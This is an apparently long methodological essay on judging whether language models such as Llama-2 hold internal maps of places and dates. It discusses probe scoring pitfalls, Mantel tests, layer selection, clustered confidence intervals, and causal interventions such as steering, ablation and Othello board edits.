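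Scoring longitude on a straight scale from −180° to 180° usually makes a map look worse than it is, but it can also make it look better. Fiji, at about 178° E, and Samoa, at about 172° W, are 10 degrees apart, but the straight scale puts them 350 degrees apart. If half the places in a sample were in Fiji and half in Samoa, the standard deviation of longitude would be 175 degrees. A probe with errors of 30 degrees, three times the real gap, would then have an R² of 0.97. Scoring predictions by great-circle distance, the shortest route over the earth's surface, avoids both problems.

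### How many other places land closer?

Gurnee and Tegmark introduced proximity error because a 500 km error matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. In a test set of about 7,900 names, a score of 0.071 means the predictions for about 560 other names were closer to a place's true position than its own prediction was.

A place's proximity error depends on the other names in the sample, so changing the sample can change the error without changing the prediction for that place. If the probe puts 100 of 1,000 names closer to Lyon's true location than it puts Lyon itself, Lyon's proximity error is 0.10. Adding 1,000 American towns, all of which the probe puts in America, lowers it to 0.05.

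Ties can also make a probe look better than it is. Read literally, the definition gives a perfect score of 0 to a probe that predicts the same point for every name, since no prediction is closer than any other. A country oracle, which puts every place at its country's centre, would also score very well, with errors mainly near borders. Ridge probes rarely produce exact ties, but anyone who scores a country oracle this way should count each tie as half.

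Proximity error can also rank models differently from R². On world places, R² rises with Llama-2 model size, from 0.881 for the 7B model to 0.896 for the 13B and 0.911 for the 70B. When the training data include all countries, the average proximity error per country is 0.071 for the 7B, 0.068 for the 13B and 0.071 for the 70B. This average weights every country equally, while countries with many places dominate R². The largest model's gains may therefore be mostly in the countries with the most places in the dataset.

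### Fifty cities are not 1,225 observations

Some studies use no probe and instead compare the distances between vectors with the distances between places. Fifty cities form 1,225 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Each city appears in 49 of them, so one misplaced city distorts 49 distances. An ordinary significance test treats the pairs as 1,225 separate observations, which makes a correlation of 0.1 highly significant (*p* < 0.001). With 50 independent observations, the same correlation would not be significant (*p* ≈ 0.5).

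The usual remedy is the Mantel test. Researchers correlate the two tables, then shuffle the cities in one table, moving whole rows and columns together, and correlate again. After thousands of shuffles, the *p*-value is the share of shuffled correlations at least as high as the real one.

This corrects for the shared cities but not for spatial autocorrelation. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly over a map. A test at the 5% level should have a false positive rate of 5%. With the strongest autocorrelation they tried, the rate was 25% to 40% for 50 sites and up to 55% for 200 sites. In a simulation with the real sites and elevations from a study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon, it was 27.5%.

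Shuffling causes this problem because it removes the smoothness of one variable as well as any link between the two. The test then compares the real correlation with correlations computed after shuffling, and these vary much less than correlations between two smooth variables. The partial Mantel test, which is meant to remove the effect of geographical distance, had nearly the same problem.

Researchers might use a partial Mantel test to check whether Llama-2's distances between places match GloVe's, or match differences in climate, after allowing for geography. The test would be unreliable here because both tables of distances would vary smoothly over the map. Testing only whether nearby places have similar vectors is easier to defend. Guillot and Rousset accept the simple Mantel test for one variable if its statistical behaviour is the same across the map. Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos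 (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, likewise found no excess of false positives when only one variable was autocorrelated, and they defend the test for hypotheses about distances.

Legendre, Fortin and Borcard (2015), in *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?*, call it incorrect to use the Mantel test to detect or control for spatial structure. For cases where both tables are autocorrelated, *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure* (2019) proposes correcting the test by restricting which shuffles are allowed. Even a valid test shows only that some spatial pattern exists, so a very crude map would pass it.

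### Picking the best layer

A language model has dozens of layers, and a study that scores them all and reports the highest has given chance many tries. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show how this inflates measures of similarity between models. If *M* comparisons have chance scores with mean μ and a spread of about σ, the expected maximum is at most

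$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}] \leq \mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where *C* is a constant. For 32 independent, bell-shaped scores, the maximum lies about 2σ above the mean on average. How much that matters depends on the sample. A correlation over 50 unrelated items has a σ of about 0.14, so the best of 32 layers could reach nearly 0.3 by luck. With 7,000 test names and an R² near 0.88, σ is only a few thousandths, and the gain would be about 0.01 at most. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of tries.

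Layer selection is a serious worry for Abdou and colleagues' 18 colour terms, but a minor one for the Llama-2 results. Gurnee and Tegmark also avoid it in their main table by fixing the layer at 60% depth. Barenholtz set aside a fifth of the training names, chose the layer that did best on them, refitted the probe on all the training names and scored it once on the test set. For the held-out continents, Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance. The training set included places from every continent, so using it to choose a layer would have leaked information about the held-out ones.

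Where no spare data exist, researchers can apply the same selection to shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in the same way at every layer, take the maximum again, and repeat. Let τ be the score that only 5% of these shuffled maxima exceed. The corrected score is

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

This has the same form as Garg's share of headroom, with a chance threshold as the floor. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure for the maximum over all pairs of layers. The shuffles are valid only if the items are interchangeable, and places grouped in countries are not. Gröger and colleagues say that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the grouping.

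### Longer vectors

A probe gets 300 numbers per name from GloVe and 4,096 from Llama-2-7B, so the extra numbers could account for part of Llama-2's lead. Barenholtz checked this by reducing the language models' vectors to their top 300 principal components. Pythia's R² fell from 0.76 to 0.74 for latitude, from 0.79 to 0.78 for longitude and from 0.70 to 0.67 for year of death. Llama-2's R² also fell by 0.02 or less. Its lead over GloVe is between 0.28 and 0.41, so the extra numbers explain very little of it. Llama-2 still used all 4,096 dimensions to compute its vectors, so the check doesn't make the models equal in other ways.

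The effect is much larger for some measures that compare two sets of vectors directly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of dot products between items. For unrelated random vectors with *d* independent dimensions and *n* items, its standard version gives a score of about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions that would be 0.8, although the vectors have nothing in common. (Real vectors have fewer independent dimensions, so the inflation is smaller.)

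Gröger and colleagues re-examined a claim that language and vision models become more alike as they improve. Their correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when they measured similarity only by how far two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours. A study that uses CKA to compare GloVe's map with Llama-2's would need the same correction.

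### Resampling countries instead of places

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with a different sample. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws test places at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this about a thousand times. It treats every place as independent evidence. But if a probe puts Peru too far north, it will probably misplace most Peruvian towns in the same direction, so a hundred such towns are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

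A standard formula gives the size of the problem. If each country has *m* places and the errors of two places in the same country have a correlation of *c*, the variance of the average error is larger than for independent places by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\,c$$

Barenholtz's 6,690 test places come from 273 countries, an average of about 25 each. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between places in the same country, the variance is about 5.7 times what it would be if the places were independent, so the interval should be 2.4 times as wide. Uneven country sizes would widen it further.

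Barenholtz therefore computed the intervals by drawing whole countries for places and whole centuries for people. On places, Llama-2's R² is 0.11 higher than the entity vectors', with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.24. The difference between the entity vectors and Pythia is 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. With nearly 6,000 places, an interval that ignored countries would probably have looked much more precise. Both language models' leads over GloVe hold up under this stricter method, for places and for dates.

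Even these intervals may be too narrow, because neighbouring countries can share errors, as neighbouring towns do, and there are only 29 centuries to draw from.

### What to report

A study that decodes places or dates from a model should give the following, in order of importance:

1. The same scores for static vectors, spelling and a constant guess, on the same test names.
2. The median and 90th-percentile errors, in great-circle kilometres or in years.
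3. R² from the sums of squares, with the standard deviation of each target.
4. The correlation within countries or centuries, using both values and ranks.
5. Confidence intervals from resampling whole countries or centuries.
6. How the researchers chose the layer, and the score with equal numbers of dimensions.

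## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can read information that the model never uses. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied how models learn from examples in a prompt. The vectors they extracted encoded an error signal that could have driven the learning, but the models did not use it when they produced text.

An intervention tests for use by editing the hidden state. If *w* holds the probe's weights for latitude, the smallest change to a hidden state *h* that raises the decoded latitude by δ degrees is

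$$h' = h + \delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

The researchers substitute *h′* for *h* and run the remaining layers. If the model uses an internal map, an edit that moves Lyon 10 degrees north should change all of the model's answers about its climate, its neighbours and its distance from Oslo, but not about its founding date.

However, the probe's direction may be the wrong one to edit the hidden state along. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, where the first is a date plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). A later date would change only the first number, but an edit along the probe's weights also lowers the second. Any effect on the output could come from that change to the second number.

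### One neuron and the decade of a song

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found several, and took them as "very strong evidence" that the model uses what the probe reads, because nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates or dates. The activation of one of them, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

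They gave the model a sentence that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", so that the next token would complete the decade. They then fixed the time neuron's activation at a series of values and recorded the five most probable next tokens. They did this for one song, one film and one book, with nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing the time neuron alone changed the predicted token in all three cases.

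So this neuron can influence the date the model states. But the test used only three works and one sentence, and a neuron that merely favours "7" over "6" after "19" would give the same result as one that shifts the model's estimate of the date. Asking the model another question whose answer depends on the date, such as whether the song first came out on vinyl or CD, would help distinguish the two explanations.

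Gurnee and Tegmark also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they list the ten predictions that worsened most.

| Neuron | Largest rise in loss | The ten predictions that suffered most |
|---|---|---|
| Space, layer 20 (no. 7573) | 2.11 | All about climate, seven of them codes for climate types |
| Space, layer 20 (no. 7423) | 1.97 | "Europe" five times, "Western" and "Southern" once each, three others |
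| Time, layer 18 (no. 9387) | 2.25 | Nine titles of songs or albums, one name |
| Time, layer 19 (no. 3610) | 1.08 | Seven titles, two years, one name |

If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 2.11 means that the probability of the right token fell to about an eighth of its previous value. The lists fit the neurons' labels only loosely. In most of the climate examples, the text has just named the climate, as in "tropical savanna climate", and supplying the matching code takes no knowledge of where the place is. Only two of the ten predictions for the last neuron in the table, the one that shifted decades, are dates. Every neuron has ten worst cases, so it's hard to say how unusual these are without the average loss or the same lists for ordinary neurons.

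### Steering along a curve

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids the problem with the probe's direction by fitting the reading and the writing separately. The method first finds functions of the date, $f_1, f_2, \dots$, that a linear probe can predict well from the hidden states. A second regression then predicts the hidden states from those functions, which gives the directions $u_k$ in which the states really move as the date changes. Together they trace a curve:

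$$\phi(z) = \sum_k f_k(z)\,u_k$$

Here *z* is the date. Modell fitted this curve to Llama-2-7B's hidden states for about 29,500 of Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books, then steered the model by adding vectors that follow the curve. This moved the release years in the model's completions towards a chosen year, though how well it worked depended on the layer and the year. This result is better evidence than the single-neuron result, because the edit can move the answer towards a particular year instead of only disrupting it.

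Modell fitted a surface for US places in the same way but did not steer along it. Many of its features single out individual states once they are rotated to be as sparse as possible, as one would expect if the model represents location as a combination of regions.

The closest steering result for space concerns objects in a described scene. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) added directions such as "right" to the hidden state just before the model answered where an object was, and the answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of cases. An edit at that point may affect the word the model is about to produce rather than the object's represented position. This explanation would be less plausible if steering one object's position also changed the model's answer about its relation to a third object.

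### Pushing cities off the map

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports the main intervention experiment on geography, done partly in answer to the criticism that Gurnee and Tegmark had shown only a correlation. It used two small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, and cities in 100 countries, each named with its province or district, as in "London, Ontario". The researchers trained probes for latitude and longitude, then changed each city's hidden state in small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the probe's error. Reversing the steps moved the probe's estimate away from the city's true position.

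For their first test, they trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Its accuracy rose when they pushed a city's representation towards the city's true position and fell when they pushed it away, while random noise made no difference. When they pushed Tokyo's representation towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

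This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from a second probe, the classifier, rather than from the model's own behaviour. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so an edit in the middle reaches the last layer even if no layer in between uses it, and the classifier can detect it there. It would be worth checking a copy of GPT-Neo with random weights, which might well give a similar result.

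The second test measured what GPT-Neo itself produced. Chen and colleagues edited the last token of the city's name at layer 12 and had the model complete a sentence saying which country the city is in. The table gives the change after 80 steps.

| Edit | Accuracy | Right answer in top five | Score for the true country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true position | +0.002 | +0.004 | +0.012 |
| Away from it | −0.50 | −0.70 | −9.25 |

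The second edit lowered accuracy by 0.50, to nearly zero, so the model must have started at about 50%. It was wrong about roughly half the cities, and giving it their true coordinates corrected almost none of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that better positions hardly helped because the model was already near its limit, but at 50% it had room to improve. If the model worked out the country from these coordinates, the true ones should have helped a great deal.

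A simpler possible explanation for the large drop is the size of the edit. With a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the probe's error by a constant. Suppose each step towards the truth cuts the error by 5% and each step away raises it by 5%. After 80 steps, the edit towards the truth has removed about 98% of the error, while the edit away has multiplied it by about 50. A city the probe had placed 1,000 km from its true position would end up about 50,000 km away, more than the circumference of the earth. The step size is invented, and a nonlinear probe would behave differently, but an edit that large could ruin any answer, even one that didn't depend on location.

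The obvious control is an equally large change in another direction, and Chen and colleagues report none for this test. A random direction is not enough. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector built for one task with other vectors of the same length. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random vector 0.18, but a vector built for a different task had an effect of 0.67. In a Llama model, only the task's own vector worked. For cities, a fair comparison would be an equally large change along the direction for population, for example.

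### Do the map's errors reappear in the answers?

Ernest Davis's test, which Marcus published in *muddles about models*, uses the distances the model itself gives from a city that the probe misplaces, and requires no edit. For example, the probe might place Newark at 50° W, in the Atlantic.

| From Newark to | True distance | Distance from the misplaced point |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1,130 km | 3,120 km |
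| London | 5,590 km | 3,940 km |

A model that used this position to estimate distances would overestimate the distance to Chicago and underestimate the distance to London. These opposite errors are useful because a model with little information about a town would also give wrong distances, but we would have no reason to expect this pattern. The model would have to answer immediately, since a recent model that reasons at length could recall the coordinates and calculate the distances.

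Even if the probe's errors matched the model's errors about distance, as predicted, that would not quite prove that the model uses the position the probe reads. A model that mistakes San José in California for the one in Costa Rica would produce both errors even if it did not compute distances from that position. Ruling this out would require editing the position in the model's representation and checking whether the distances it gives change to match.

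Davis's prediction that the errors will not match still seems unresolved. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) comes close to addressing it. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of places from a model trained on local descriptions of them. But a linear probe predicting the distance between two places from both hidden states had an R² of only 0.20.

That low score isn't evidence against a map. Moving a place east takes it farther from places in the west and closer to those in the east, and if the places are spread symmetrically, the two effects cancel. Even a linear probe given the exact coordinates of both places would therefore predict distance with an R² of about 0. Testing the bet requires comparing the distances the model outputs with those calculated from its decoded coordinates.

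There is some reason to think Davis would win. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models reasoning tasks about relations between entities, some with invented names. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relations, mainly by storing links between pairs of entities and combining them as needed, rather than by placing all the entities in one coordinate system. When the researchers altered the stored links, the answers changed in predictable ways. If models handle real cities similarly, they might answer distance questions using stored facts about pairs of cities, and the hidden states could contain a good map that doesn't affect the answers.

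A task in the opposite direction gives weak evidence of the same kind. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* asked three recent open models to describe places in Los Angeles and London. Before any tuning, two of the models' descriptions matched the true ones less well than randomly drawn descriptions did, and the third model's matched them only slightly better. However, the scores measure similarity to the wording of Airbnb listings, so an untuned model loses points for style as well as geography.

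### Othello, where the world is known

Nobody knows what a map inside Llama-2 should look like, if there is one. The board game Othello is easier to study because the moves determine the board. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's own. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Probes could recover the board from the model, even though it was trained only on moves.

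Garg retested this with 1,000 games of random legal moves. The baseline uses when each square was last played and by whom, but it never flips a disc. Each predictor's score is the share of squares it labels correctly. Always predicting the most common label scores 0.46.

| What the probe must predict | Baseline without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
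| Mine, theirs or empty, for the player to move | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The linear probe scores 0.99 when the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs", which closes 92% of the gap between a perfect score and a baseline that ignores the central rule of the game. When the same discs are labelled black and white, the probe scores below that baseline, and this result alone could easily lead to the mistaken conclusion that the model has no linear representation of the board.

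The reason is a multiplication. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square, and let *p* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then the label relative to the player is

$$m = p\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = p\,m$$

If the hidden state stores *m*, recovering the colour requires multiplying it by *p*. A linear probe can't do this, but a nonlinear probe can, at least roughly, which would explain its accuracy of 0.89. Averaged over a game, about 46% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 0.73 (0.46 + 0.54/2), close to the linear probe's 0.74.

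A low probe score can mean that researchers chose the wrong target, as they might by putting longitude on a linear scale. Comparing the score with a baseline doesn't rule this out, because researchers learn only that this particular target works poorly.

Othello also makes interventions easy to judge. If researchers flip one disc in the model's hidden state, the rules determine exactly which moves become legal. Kenneth Li and colleagues made such edits, as did Neel Nanda and colleagues, who introduced the "mine" and "theirs" labels. In both studies, the model's predicted moves largely changed to fit the edited board. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than anything available for places, because researchers can check its predictions against a whole set of legal moves.

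### What removing a direction leaves behind

Researchers often delete the probe's direction from a hidden state, rather than moving the state along it, and check whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* shows why the result is hard to interpret. Suppose a hidden state stores the same value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). The model's performance collapses if it also uses the first copy, and doesn't change if it uses the second. In both cases the hidden state still contains *y*, so neither result shows whether the model needed *y*.

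Training a new probe after the deletion tests whether the information is gone. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has had an odd or even number of ones, the new probe was essentially as accurate as the old one. In one model, the old probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988.

A more thorough method removes one probe's direction, trains another probe, removes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or a set limit is reached. On two of the tasks, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when a single direction was deleted, as if they hardly used the information. Deleting the whole set reduced accuracy above chance by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. But in one training run, the model still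 solved the task after 23 deletions brought the probe down to chance, so information can be easy to decode at a layer even when the model doesn't need it there.

Larger models probably store more redundant copies of the same information. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) found about 40 features for each year from 2020 to 2024. Removing and amplifying such features had asymmetric effects, and the paper suggests that the model stores time redundantly, so amplifying a few features can't reliably override the others. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that the same edit can also have opposite effects at different points in a context.

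Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which an edit changed the output by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and other work in which causal methods produced explanations even for networks with random weights. It recommends comparing the results of interventions, like those of probes, with results from randomised networks.

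Deletion tests on places have a further problem that better deletion would not fix. Nearly all the variation in latitude lies between countries, so deleting everything that predicts latitude would probably also delete much of what distinguishes one country from another, such as Norway from Egypt. The model might then fail to name a city's currency or language, but that would happen whether it had been using a map or a list of countries.

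An edit within one country would be more informative. Researchers could move Lille along the directions that order places within countries, which Barenholtz found by subtracting each country's average, until the probe put it near Marseille. They could then ask the model whether Lille is closer to Brussels or to Barcelona. Lille would still be French, so if this edit changed the answer and an equally large edit in an unrelated direction did not, the reason could not be a country label, though it could still be a label for the region.
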